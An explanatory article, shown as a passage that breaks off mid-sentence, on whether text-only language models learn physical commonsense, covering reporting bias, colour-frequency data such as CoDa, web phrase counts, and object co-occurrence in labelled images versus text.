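# Physical commonsense in language models trained on text alone, and the evidence from word co-occurrence in text and images

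## What physical commonsense is, and what a text-only model learns from

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of the colour, size, material and usual location of objects, and of the results of ordinary actions. A standard example is that bananas are yellow, which most people agree on. Yet in *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in the books Google has digitised.

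A writer who expects readers to picture a yellow banana has no need to mention its colour, but might mention that a banana is green, and so unripe, or brown, and possibly past eating. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described this habit as a maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting gap between how often people mention something and how often it occurs.

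A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. A text-only model is trained without images, sound, video or action. It is an open question how far such a model can learn facts that writers leave out, and whether training on images supplies what text lacks.

### Properties, events and appearances

Researchers disagree on what counts as physical commonsense. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, a test made of practical questions, include objects' physical properties, their affordances (the actions they allow) and the ways people can manipulate them. *PACS* (2022) divides the field into intuitive physics, meaning the outcome of interactions between objects, and common knowledge of how things function. The survey *Generative Physical AI in Vision* (2025) treats this inconsistency as a main obstacle to comparing models, and describes one scheme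 with sixteen sub-categories, from object permanence to thermodynamics. Researchers often use the term for three different abilities, and a model could have any one of them without the others.

Knowing that a lemon is yellow means knowing one of its properties, which a single word can express. Properties are generally true but have exceptions (a rotten apple is not edible), so a good test allows for degrees. Paik and colleagues did this in the Color Dataset, or CoDa. They paid online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects has each of eleven colours, then averaged the ratings to get a colour distribution for each object. The lemon's distribution is 73% yellow. The dataset has 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with two to four, such as apples, and 115 with no fixed set, such as shirts. Paik and colleagues expected reporting bias to be worst for the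 single-colour objects, because readers will assume the colour without being told.

Predicting that a dropped glass may break requires linking an action to a result through the object's properties, which takes more than attaching a colour word to a noun. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, write such links as rules that hold with some probability, for example that what shatters is rigid and what people plug in uses electricity. They point out that nobody writes down that a house one can walk inside must be bigger than oneself, because any reader can work it out. An item in *PIQA* asks how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right answer is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, which creates suction. The wrong answer uses nearly the same words but has the person keep pushing.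 Reporting bias affects events as well as colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones.

Knowing what a lemon looks like, or how its skin feels, is different again. Colours lie on a continuous spectrum. A model could name every object's colour correctly by storing pairs of words, yet have no information about which colours are close to each other. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) raise this point about their own results in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, and suggest asking whether a model places scarlet within red. That question would test relations among colours, which words can express. It would not test the experience of seeing scarlet, and it is hard to think of a test in words that could.

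### Learning by predicting words

Text enters a model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the usual formula for the probability that a language model assigns to a sequence of n tokens:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. During training, the software compares the model's prediction with the token that really comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token. For example, if a training text contains "Most bananas are yellow" and the model gave "yellow" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If the probability had been 0.8, the penalty would be about 0.2. The penalty depends on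 how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true.

GPT models are trained this way, to continue a text. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are instead trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. This difference affects how a model can be tested. In "The ___ lemon rolled away", a gap-filling model can use the word "lemon", but a model that continues text has to predict the colour before it reaches the noun. Paik and colleagues therefore ran models of the second kind over each complete sentence eleven times, once per colour, and took the most probable version. Liu and colleagues put the colour at the end of the sentence and compared the probabilities of the eleven colour words there. Given a sentence to complete about the colour that most bananas are commonly known to have, RoBERTa ranked green first in their test.

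That answer fits the simplest pattern a model could learn from training, which is co-occurrence. Two items co-occur when they appear together, as "green" and "banana" do in the same stretch of text. A model that learned only co-occurrence would reproduce the colours given in the books. But training rewards a model for using anything that improves its predictions, including wider context. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may learn what a word such as "most" implies. Writers who mention an unusual colour seldom say that most bananas have it, so the full sentence can make yellow the likelier answer even where co-occurrence alone would favour green.

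Similarity between words gives a model a less direct way to learn facts that nobody states. Linguists have long held that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea that J. R. Firth popularised in the 1950s. A model trained on many sentences about peeling oranges can treat the rarer word "tangerine" much like "orange", because the two words appear in similar contexts. This method can miss differences between similar things, such as the colours of lemons and limes, because "lemon" and "lime" both appear near "squeeze", "slice" and "sour".

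### Adding images, and measuring what a model has learned

A vision-language model learns from images together with text. It can answer in words a question such as "Which banana is ripe?" about a photograph of a fruit bowl. In the usual design, as Vo describes it, a visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and another component lets a language model use those vectors as it predicts each word. Grounding means linking words to something other than words, here mostly to images. A model has grounded "yellow" to some degree if it connects the word with yellow regions in photographs. In many experiments, researchers train a model on images and then question it in words alone to find out whether anything it learned from the images carries over into language.

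Objects can co-occur in images too, as when a banana and a bowl appear in the same photograph. Researchers can count such pairs in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects, their attributes and their relations. For comparison, they can use a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples such as (banana, has colour, yellow). The main commonsense knowledge graph is ConceptNet.

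A probe tests a model's knowledge using either its predictions for a fixed sentence, such as "Most bananas are ___", or its internal states. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, asked for the colours of 109 objects in 13 phrasings and found that scores depended heavily on the phrasing, so fixed sentences don't measure knowledge alone. To probe internal states, Paik and colleagues froze each model and trained a small extra network to turn its internal vectors into colour distributions. Because the extra network also learns, they measured how much training data it needed.

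Two measures recur in the results. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first choice is the correct or most typical answer. CoDa puts about 80% of the carrot's distribution on orange, so a model that ranks orange first scores a hit, whatever it does with the other ten colours. Rank correlation compares the whole ordering. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

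where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's places in the two orderings. It runs from −1 to 1, and several papers multiply it by 100. Say that people order the colours of apples as red, green, yellow, brown, and that a model produces green, red, yellow, brown. Two colours are one place out, Σd² is 2, and ρ is 0.8, although the model's first choice is wrong. A model that produces red, brown, yellow, green gets the first choice right and reaches only 0.2.

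Top-1 accuracy and rank correlation can each mislead when used alone. Paik and colleagues warn that top-1 accuracy favours objects that come in few colours, which makes a comparison between carrots and shirts misleading. Rank correlation disfavours carrots, because much of the score depends on the order of colours that carrots hardly ever have.

### The blurred edges of "text alone"

A text-only model is trained without images, but the people and programs that produced its text may well have had images to work from.

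Text often describes what things look like, most plainly in captions. *Concadia* (2021) estimated from a sample of 10,000 articles that about 91% of the images on English Wikipedia have a caption, and that 6% have a hidden description for readers who cannot see the picture. Visual description is also common in other text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 1,024-token passages by content. In ordinary web text, 27.7% of the passages named visible things, 14.1% described visual attributes such as colour or shape, and 13.5% dealt with spatial or part-whole relations. These figures don't measure accuracy, so a passage about green bananas would count as visual description.

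Hagström and Johansson gave a BERT model extra training on captions and on questions about images, without the images. It then did about as well on a test of visual properties as models that had also trained on the images. They suggest this may be because the extra text resembles the test, or because captions have less reporting bias than ordinary prose.

People also write down obvious facts when asked. Psychologists collect such facts in lists called property norms. In the set that Hagström and Johansson used, 30 people described each object; 29 mentioned that a fern is green, and 17 mentioned that a cherry has a stalk. ConceptNet grew out of a project in which volunteers supplied everyday facts. Any such list on the public web can end up in a training corpus, so a model can learn obvious facts from text that people wrote specifically to state them.

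The newest complication is that some training text is written by other models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Developers also generate text specifically for training. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call such text a standard component of training in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and cite a project that rephrased two trillion tokens.

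Some of the models that write or process this material have trained on images. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a vision-language model to extract text for a language model from a huge collection of PDF documents. *It's All Training* (2026) describes language models trained entirely on machine-written text, with questions from a version of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. It is hard to say how much visual knowledge language models gain this way. Text extraction mostly passes on words already in the document, and the questions in *It's All Training* start from Wikipedia articles. The estimate by Visokay and colleagues covers all AI text, whether or not the model that produced it had processed images.

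Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 therefore give clearer evidence about human writing than a model trained in 2026 can. A correct answer from either kind of model shows that written language can convey the fact, but not that the fact could have got into the text without anyone looking at the object.

### Three claims that need separate tests

The case against training on text alone rests on three claims: text misrepresents physical facts, models learn the distortion, and images correct it. The abstract of Paik and colleagues' paper, whose title refers to a thought experiment about an octopus that meets human life only through language, makes all three. Each claim could be false while the others are true, and each needs a different comparison to test it.

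A researcher can test whether text misrepresents physical facts without using a model, by comparing counts of what texts contain with an independent record of the world, such as the ratings in CoDa. The banana example makes such misrepresentation plausible but doesn't prove it, because pairs of neighbouring words are only a small part of what a text conveys.

To show that models inherit the distortion, a researcher has to compare a model's answers with both the text and people's judgments. Errors alone are not enough, because they may not come from the text. The books might lead a model to call bananas green, for example, but not blue. The text could also be distorted without the model's answers being distorted. Liu and colleagues found that the largest text-only models they tested named the right colour for more than 80% of single-colour objects, far above the accuracy achieved by counting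 word pairs.

Testing the claim that images repair the damage requires two models that differ only in the images. Vision-language models usually receive captions too, and Hagström and Johansson's result shows that the captions could account for much of a gain. The choice of property also matters. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that colour is an easy case for vision-language models, because black looks about the same on a pair of shoes as on a horse. A model can combine what it has learned about "yellow" and about "banana" even if captions rarely put the two words together. "Before" has no similarly consistent appearance in "before a game" and "before an exam", so an improvement on colours would not show whether images help models learn relations like "before".

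## How often texts state obvious facts

Programs that collected facts from text used to rely heavily on counting, treating a claim as more likely to be true the more often it turned up. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), questioned this by comparing how often people write about things with how common those things are. They used KNEXT, a program that turns sentences into general claims. It had produced "The Earth may revolve around the Sun" 327 times and the reverse 126 times, so counting favoured the right answer. But it had also produced almost a million claims that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen.

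### Counts from a trillion words of web text

Most of Gordon and Van Durme's figures come from a Google table of short phrases, drawn from about a trillion words of web pages from around 2006. For body parts, they counted phrases that begin with "his", "her", "my" or "your". Eyes appeared about 18.5 million times, roughly 390 times as often as the spleen, which appeared 47,216 times. The gallbladder appeared 17,419 times.

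These phrases imply that people have eyes and spleens without stating it, as in a sentence about her eyes filling with tears. The 47,000 mentions of somebody's spleen are more than enough for a reader to conclude that people have spleens. The counts mislead only a reader or program that judges how common something is by how often it is mentioned.

The same problem affects actions. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although everyone breathes all day. "Inhaled" is nearly six times as common as "exhaled", although people do both equally often. "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Some of that gap may come from sentences such as "it was late and we went home", where "late" refers to the time of day. But KNEXT, which extracted claims about people, produced 31,168 about being late and only 14 about being on time.

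Extraction can add further distortions. Breathing appears more often than murder in KNEXT's output (41,215 times versus 16,890), partly because the program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. Repetition was also a poor guide to quality. In an earlier evaluation of 480 KNEXT claims, people judged claims extracted more than once to be more acceptable than those extracted only once, but further repetitions made little difference.

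Gordon and Van Durme could use official statistics for crashes. The table below gives their figures for travel in the United States in 2006, along with the number of times the web text mentions each kind of crash or accident. The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Miles per crash | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
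| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Per mile, a motorcycle is about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions. The web pages cover more than one country and more than one year, so the absolute numbers in the last column aren't very informative, but this can't explain such large differences between the rows.

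The pattern is milder for outcomes. "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People also write about winning an Academy Award over three times as often as they write about being nominated for one.

Gordon and Van Durme chose these examples to show that the distortion exists. They acknowledge that measuring how widespread it is would require real-world frequencies for many kinds of fact, and that nobody has collected these for most everyday facts.

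### Why people leave things out

The usual explanation is the maxim of quantity, which Grice (1975) compared in *Logic and Conversation* to helping someone mend a car. A person who needs four screws expects you to hand them four, not two or six.

Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, because extra information might only waste time and his maxim of relevance might already exclude it. But he noted that listeners may look for a point in the extra information and be misled. Someone who hears about a "yellow banana" may wonder what the other bananas were like.

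Gordon and Van Durme add a second motive, which is that people talk about what interests them. This accounts for murder better than Grice's maxim does. From the two motives they develop five hypotheses about what people report:

- People seldom make an expected fact the main point of what they say. They mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but not a man with two legs or a yellow pencil.
- People report what they value, even when it is unsurprising. News of a forest fire covers the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but rarely the chipmunks. Brown hair is so common that mentioning it tells the reader little, yet "brown hair" still outnumbers "red hair" by 594,997 to 382,989. Even so, red hair gets far more than its share.
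- People leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.
- The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report sport, and an encyclopedia will differ from a novel.
- Some basic knowledge never gets stated, because it is innate or because children learn it by handling things before they can talk. Examples are that solid objects keep their shape and colour, that an object can't be in two places at once, and that people can't walk through walls.

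The claim that texts never state basic knowledge matters most for physical commonsense. Counting phrases is a poor way to test it, because a missing phrase shows only that nobody used those words. Taken literally, the claim is also too strong, since Gordon and Van Durme's own paper states the facts in question, as do many works on child development. It would be safer to say that texts hardly ever state such facts.

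Web counts also can't separate what people came across from what they chose to mention. An experiment can separate the two because the researchers decide what the speakers see. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, had 31 Dutch-speaking students each describe one of six pictured objects so that a partner could pick it out. No picture contained two objects of the same kind, so a noun such as "tomato" was always enough to identify the object. The speakers still named the colour of 75.3% of the oddly coloured objects, against 14.3% of the normally coloured ones. In a separate experiment, other people had rated how typical each colour was for each object. Speakers tended to name a colour more often when its typicality rating was lower (a correlation of −0.86).

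This strongly supports the idea that people report the unexpected. It fits Grice's maxim less well, because a speaker who gave only the necessary information would not have mentioned colour. Westerbeek and colleagues think that an odd colour catches the speaker's attention. *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* (2016) argues that such extra words can be efficient, and therefore cooperative. On either account, people will mention blue tomatoes more often than their frequency in the world would predict.

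Evidence from everyday conversation suggests the same but is harder to interpret. In *Remarkable Features*, Bergey (2023) took adjective–noun pairs from recordings of 64 American families at home and from conversations between British adults. Online workers answered questions such as how common it is for a cow to be a brown cow, rating 4,779 of the pairs on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always", with "about half the time" as the midpoint. The estimated average rating was 0.85 points below the midpoint for parents' speech to children and 0.93 points below it for adults' speech to each other. Parents of younger children mentioned typical features somewhat more often. *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* (Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky, 2020) had reported the same pattern from a smaller set of pairs.

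However, the midpoint is a questionable baseline because shirts come in so many colours that each applies to fewer than half of them. A speaker who named the colour of every shirt, with no preference for unusual ones, would still score well below "about half the time" for any one colour. The ratings are consistent with selective reporting but don't prove it, and Westerbeek and colleagues' experiment is better evidence.

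### How Paik and colleagues built CoDa

Paik and colleagues first tried to get their record of colours from an image search. They asked people instead because lighting varied, software separated objects from their backgrounds imperfectly, and pixel values were hard to match to the colour names people use.

They started with object names from Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs, and dropped those that appeared fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, such as "dog bed", which appeared 19 times. From the remaining 687 names they removed words for people, words for transparent things such as windows, very general words such as "food", and names of more than two words, which left 521. The eleven colours are the basic colour terms of English according to a 1969 study by Berlin and Kay: black, white, grey, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown.

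Workers in the United States saw an object's name without a picture and rated how often the object has each colour on a scale from 1 to 5. They earned a dollar for 25 objects and spent about 14 seconds on each. Every batch included spinach as a check, and Paik and colleagues rejected the batch unless the worker's rating for spinach was more than half green. They also removed ten ratings that conflicted with the average for the object. One worker had rated stop signs equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

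Because the workers saw only the objects' names, CoDa records what Americans believe about the objects' colours. These beliefs are a reasonable substitute for the actual colours when the objects are familiar, but colours can vary by place. Paik and colleagues point out that carrots come in more colours in some Asian countries, and that the colour of fire hydrants varies within the United States. The workers also selected an average of 6.2 colours per object, which gave small scores to many colours that the objects rarely have.

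### Colour words in books, Wikipedia and questions

Paik and colleagues compared these ratings with text from Google Books, Wikipedia and VQA, a dataset of questions that people wrote about photographs. They counted two- and three-word phrases in which a colour comes before the name of an object. The banana example comes from the Google Books counts, where "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana".

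They calculated two quantities for each object. In the formulas, φ(o) is the number of times the object's name o appears, φ(c, o) is the number of times it appears after the colour c, and C is the set of eleven colours. The percentage of mentions that come with any colour is

Freq(o) = (100 / φ(o)) × Σ φ(c, o), summed over all c in C

and the share of a particular colour c\* among those coloured mentions is

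P(c\* | o) = φ(c\*, o) / Σ φ(c, o), again summed over all c in C

Suppose "banana" appears 1,000 times in a small collection, 43 times after "green", 10 times after "yellow" and 3 times after "brown". Then Freq is 5.6, because 56 of the 1,000 mentions include a colour. Green's share of those 56 is 77% and yellow's is 18%. Freq measures how often writers mention colour, and the shares measure which colours they mention when they do. Freq can therefore be low even when the shares match the colours of real bananas.

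The table shows the averages for each group of objects. The "top colour" column is the top-1 accuracy of choosing the most common colour word in the text.

| Text | Objects | Mentions with a colour (%) | Top colour matches (%) | Rank correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books | Single-colour | 5.6 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Google Books | Two to four colours | 9.7 | 30.3 | 47.1 |
| Google Books | Any colour | 20.3 | 33.9 | 43.5 |
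| Wikipedia | Single-colour | 1.5 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Wikipedia | Two to four colours | 1.9 | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Wikipedia | Any colour | 3.0 | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| VQA | Single-colour | 0.7 | 16.7 | 27.4 |
| VQA | Two to four colours | 2.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| VQA | Any colour | 2.6 | 27.8 | 33.7 |

The percentages of mentions that include a colour fit Grice's maxim. In Google Books, mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts, include a colour word 3.6 times as often as mentions of single-colour objects such as carrots. Wikipedia and VQA show the same order with lower figures. An earlier laboratory study by Sedivy, which Westerbeek and colleagues describe, supports this interpretation. Speakers mentioned the colour of things like yellow bananas much less often than that of things like yellow cars.

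The median object in CoDa appears 4.64 million times in Google Books, so even if only 5.6% of those mentions included a colour, that would be about 260,000 mentions. If books give a wrong picture of objects' colours, it's because of which colours writers choose to mention rather than a shortage of mentions.

For 43.9% of the 198 single-colour objects, the most common colour word in Google Books matches the colour that people chose. Guessing at random among eleven colours would be right about 9% of the time, so the counts do carry information about the typical colour. Writers' preference for the unusual probably explains many of the 111 mismatches, but it may not explain all of them. For example, "red cabbage" is the name of a variety, and "green banana" also appears in "green banana leaf", where "green" can describe the leaf.

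Wikipedia and VQA do worse, but they are also far smaller, so the gap may not reflect a difference in bias between genres. The median object appears about 10,300 times in Wikipedia and only 25 times in VQA. At a rate of about 2%, 25 mentions would include a colour less than once on average, so the VQA figures for matches and rank correlation deserve little weight.

### Why rank correlation is unfair to carrots

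Paik and colleagues point out that, on every measure except top-1 accuracy, the colours in the texts match people's ratings less closely for single-colour objects than for others. They set top-1 accuracy aside because it favours objects with few colours, but rank correlation favours objects with many.

Liu and colleagues report, for example, that a carrot's CoDa score is 0.797 for orange, 0.023 for brown and zero for black. The ten colours other than orange share about 0.2, an average of 0.02 each. Whether brown or green comes second depends on how a few workers moved their sliders. The order of these ten colours is therefore largely noise, but rank correlation gives it as much weight as anything else.

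A text that ranks the wrong colour first for carrots can have a higher Spearman correlation with people's rankings than a text that ranks the right colour first. With eleven colours and no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − Σd²/220. If a text puts orange first, as people do, but has the other ten colours in a random order, Σd² averages 165 and the correlation averages 0.25. If a text puts brown first and orange second but agrees with people about the remaining nine, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.99.

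The correlation falls less for objects with several typical colours. If a text ranks an object's four main colours correctly and the other seven at random, the average correlation is 0.75. So a text that ranked the typical colours of carrots and apples equally well would still have a much lower correlation for carrots.

Tied ratings also affect the score. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CoDa* lists the ratings for a ruler, in which brown has 31%, yellow 30%, and blue, green, pink, purple and red 3.6% each. Researchers normally give tied items the average of their ranks. Suppose people's ratings for a carrot put orange first and tied the other ten colours. A text that mentioned only orange carrots would produce the same ranking and score a perfect 1. A text that put orange first but mentioned each of the other ten a different number of times would score 0.5, whatever their order.

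However, noise alone does not explain the average correlation for single-colour objects in Google Books, which is 0.417. A random order of minor colours would give only 0.25, even if the top colour were always right. Ties may account for part of the difference. People's rankings of the minor colours may also partly match those from books, for instance with brown above purple in both.

The differences between the groups are small. Single-colour objects score 1.8 points below any-colour objects in Google Books, while scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 30 points. With 198 objects in one group and 115 in the other, chance could easily produce this gap. The gap of 5.4 points between single-colour objects and those with two to four colours is about twice its standard error, so its statistical significance is borderline.

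Paik and colleagues also used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the shares themselves and is zero when two distributions are identical. In Google Books it averages 0.27 for single-colour objects and 0.15 for any-colour ones. This measure avoids the problem of ordering tiny scores, but it also favours any-colour objects. A text that used all eleven colour words equally often for every object would match the ratings for shirts quite well and those for carrots badly, despite containing no information about either. The evidence that writers mention obvious colours less often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they misrepresent those colours more than others.

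### What counts of short phrases leave out

All these figures come from counting colour words that appear just before a noun. They leave out "Bananas are yellow when ripe", which states the fact outright, and "The banana was still green", where "still" lets a reader infer that bananas do not stay green. Gordon and Van Durme list several other types of sentence that reveal an unstated fact, such as "Both my legs hurt". Paik and colleagues accept that their counts only approximate the full set of colour descriptions, and say that a more exact count would need software that analyses the grammar of each sentence.

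Liu and colleagues add that a longer passage may give an object's typical colour without putting the two words side by side. They also note that Google Books covers more than eight million books but is not necessarily representative of any particular language model's training data, which might include more cookery sites or picture books.

Gordon and Van Durme suggested that reporting bias might, at worst, set an upper limit on how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text. Phrase counts can't establish such a limit, because the 43.9% is the success rate of a very simple method that keeps only the colour word and the noun from each sentence.

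## How objects occur together in images, compared with texts and knowledge graphs

Researchers can count the objects that appear in photographs, including those people might not think to mention in writing, such as the sink in a kitchen. A computer can count these objects only after a person or a program has labelled them, so the counts are of words attached to images. This makes them easy to compare with counts from ordinary text, but they also depend on people's choices, including which photographs to take and what to label.

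### Counting pairs in pictures and in text

Gupta, Schwing and Hoiem, in *ViCo*, a 2019 method for building word vectors from labelled images, counted four kinds of co-occurrence:

- For objects in the same scene, the program lists every object in a Visual Genome photograph and adds one to the count for each pair on the list. A photograph of a dinner table adds one to fork and spoon, and one to plate and glass.
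- For objects and their attributes, it takes one labelled region at a time and pairs the object with each of its attributes, such as rice with white.
- For attributes of the same region, it pairs the attributes with each other, such as green with leafy.
- For objects and their categories, it uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, and pairs each object with the broader categories it belongs to, such as fork with utensil.

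The categories come from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning, so the pairs of objects and categories depend more on WordNet than on the images.

Researchers also have to choose how to count repeated objects in an image. Six chairs in a dining room, for example, can count six times or once. Lüddecke, Agostini and colleagues (2019) tried both methods in *Distributional semantics of objects in visual scenes in comparison to text*. When they used labels alone, they generally got the best results by recording only whether a type of object was present.

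In text, a program usually moves a window along the words and counts every pair inside it. In "She left the laptop on her desk", a window of two words on either side of "laptop" excludes "desk", but a window of twenty words includes it. Le, Uijlings and Bernardi (2013), in *Exploiting language models for visual recognition*, used both widths on about 2.7 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia. From each, they estimated how likely an object is in a given type of scene, such as a car on a highway, and measured how far the estimates were from counts in labelled photographs. The distance was 32.6 for the narrow window and 23.7 for the wide one. It was 11.9 for a topic model, which groups nouns by shared themes, although that model learned from a different collection of text. Counts from a narrow window may therefore miss much of the information in text about where objects belong.

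### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts favour common things. Most indoor photographs include a wall, so "wall" will have a high count with almost any household object. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing how often two items occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of scenes, or of stretches of text, that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. If x and y occur independently, the PMI is 0. Each additional point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

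The invented counts below are for shirts and ears, which often share a photograph because both come with people.

| | Photographs | Stretches of text |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| With "shirt" | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| With "ear" | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| With both, expected by chance | 200 | 80 |
| With both, actual | 800 | 40 |
| PMI | 2 | −1 |

In the photographs, a fifth of the scenes have a shirt and a tenth have an ear, so by chance we would expect both in a fiftieth of the scenes, or 200. They actually appear together in 800, four times as many, and log₂ 4 is 2. In the text, the pair appears half as often as expected by chance, and log₂ ½ is −1. This is because writers mention a shirt or an ear when it matters to the story, and both seldom matter at once.

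A reader who learns from some sentences that people have ears, and from others that people wear shirts, can work out that ears and shirts are often in the same place. PMI measures only the direct link between two words, so the −1 doesn't show that the connection can't be inferred from the text.

PMI is also unreliable for rare items. If two objects each appear in only one of the 10,000 photographs, and it happens to be the same one, their PMI is 13.3, far above that of shirts and ears. A pair that never occurs together has no finite PMI. Researchers often replace negative values with zero, or give more weight to pairs with higher counts.

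### Whether scenes and texts group objects alike

To capture indirect links, researchers give each object a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what it occurs with. Two objects count as similar if they occur with similar things, even if they never appear together.

Lüddecke and colleagues built a vector for each type of object from 82,081 photographs in COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 types of everyday object. For each object in each photograph, they recorded which other types were present, then averaged the records for each type. The vector for "fork" shows how often a photograph with a fork also has a knife, a cup or a bicycle. They built a second set of vectors by covering the object with a black box and running the rest of the picture through an image-recognition network. Then they asked 20 people to rate pairs of objects for similarity (a train and a car both have wheels and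 carry passengers) and for relatedness (a remote control and a television are related but not alike).

The table shows the rank correlation between the people's ratings and the vectors, for the 165 pairs that all the methods covered.

| Source of the vectors | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (labels and network) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Text, 100 billion words of news | 0.71 | 0.74 |
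| Text, 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Photographs and 100 billion words of news | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The photographs did as well as the text despite being a much smaller source, but the labels alone did far worse. On a larger set of 250 pairs, the labels scored 0.47 for similarity and 0.49 for relatedness. Adding the network raised these scores to 0.66 and 0.70. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so its training data was not limited to the photographs in COCO.

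Text also did much better on 626 pairs from a list of more general words. The best vectors from text reached 0.78, and the best from photographs reached 0.43. Some of the pairs contained words that are hard to photograph, such as "art" and "game". Others, such as "guitar" and "rock", are related only if "rock" means music.

Texts and photographs predicted about equally well which everyday objects people consider alike. This counts against the idea that text gives a badly distorted picture of objects in general, but it provides little evidence about particular facts, such as the colours of lemons and limes.

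Sources with equal scores can also contain different information. Sadeghi, McClelland and Hoffman (2015), in *You shall know an object by the company it keeps*, applied the same method to 15,875 photographs, all labelled by one person, and to 87 million words of British text. They compared both with a list of properties that students had written for each object. On the students' list, fences and gates resembled furniture because all are man-made and often wooden. In the photographs, fences and gates resembled each other and were linked to farm animals, but not to elephants. Pieces of furniture in the photographs had little in common with each other, because desks are in offices and dressers are in bedrooms. Dressers were linked to clothes instead.

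Overall, the photographs agreed with the students' list better than the text did. But the text had only 87 million words, less than a thousandth of the larger text collection that Lüddecke and colleagues used, so the result may partly reflect a shortage of text.

Brain scans also suggest that images and text carry different information. Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics of vision*, derived vectors from 22,210 labelled scenes and compared them with vectors from about 100 billion words. They showed people pictures of single objects from 81 categories, and used each set of vectors to predict the brain's response to categories left out of the fitting. The scene vectors predicted responses best in a region that responds strongly to places. The text vectors predicted responses in every region tested, but did so best in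 regions that respond to objects. The scene vectors mostly grouped objects by setting, such as kitchen or office, while the text vectors also grouped them by type, such as vehicles or seats.

Gupta and colleagues separated these kinds of similarity by using a separate set of vectors for each type of count. The table compares two of these sets with GloVe, a standard set of vectors from text. A value near 1 means the vectors for the two words are almost the same, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

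| Pair | Same scene | Objects and attributes | Text (GloVe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop, desk | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| keyboard, mouse | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| purple, violet | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| bench, pew | −0.14 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| driver, car | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| thigh, ankle | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The scales differ between columns, so comparing pairs within a column is safer. In the scene vectors, laptops are closer to desks than thighs are to ankles, but in the text vectors, thighs and ankles are the closer pair. Benches and pews share attributes but not settings, which can be seen only by counting attributes and settings separately.

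Gupta and colleagues also had a program sort 495 words that are frequent in Visual Genome into groups, and compared the groups with 13 categories made by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, GloVe scored 0.52, and GloVe combined with the image-based vectors scored 0.65. Without WordNet, the combination scored 0.58, so about half of the gain depended on WordNet. Choosing words that are common in an image dataset also favours the image-based vectors.

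In a smaller test of 30 analogies, the image-based vectors completed "rice is to white as spinach is to" with "green", whereas GloVe gave "blue". Both methods were right on 19, only the image-based vectors were right on eight, and only GloVe was right on three. That difference could be due to chance.

### When text predicted photographs better than photographs did

Le and colleagues tested the two sources more directly. They hid the name of one object in a labelled photograph and had a program guess it from the names of the others. The program scored each candidate o by multiplying how common it is by how likely each visible object is in its presence:

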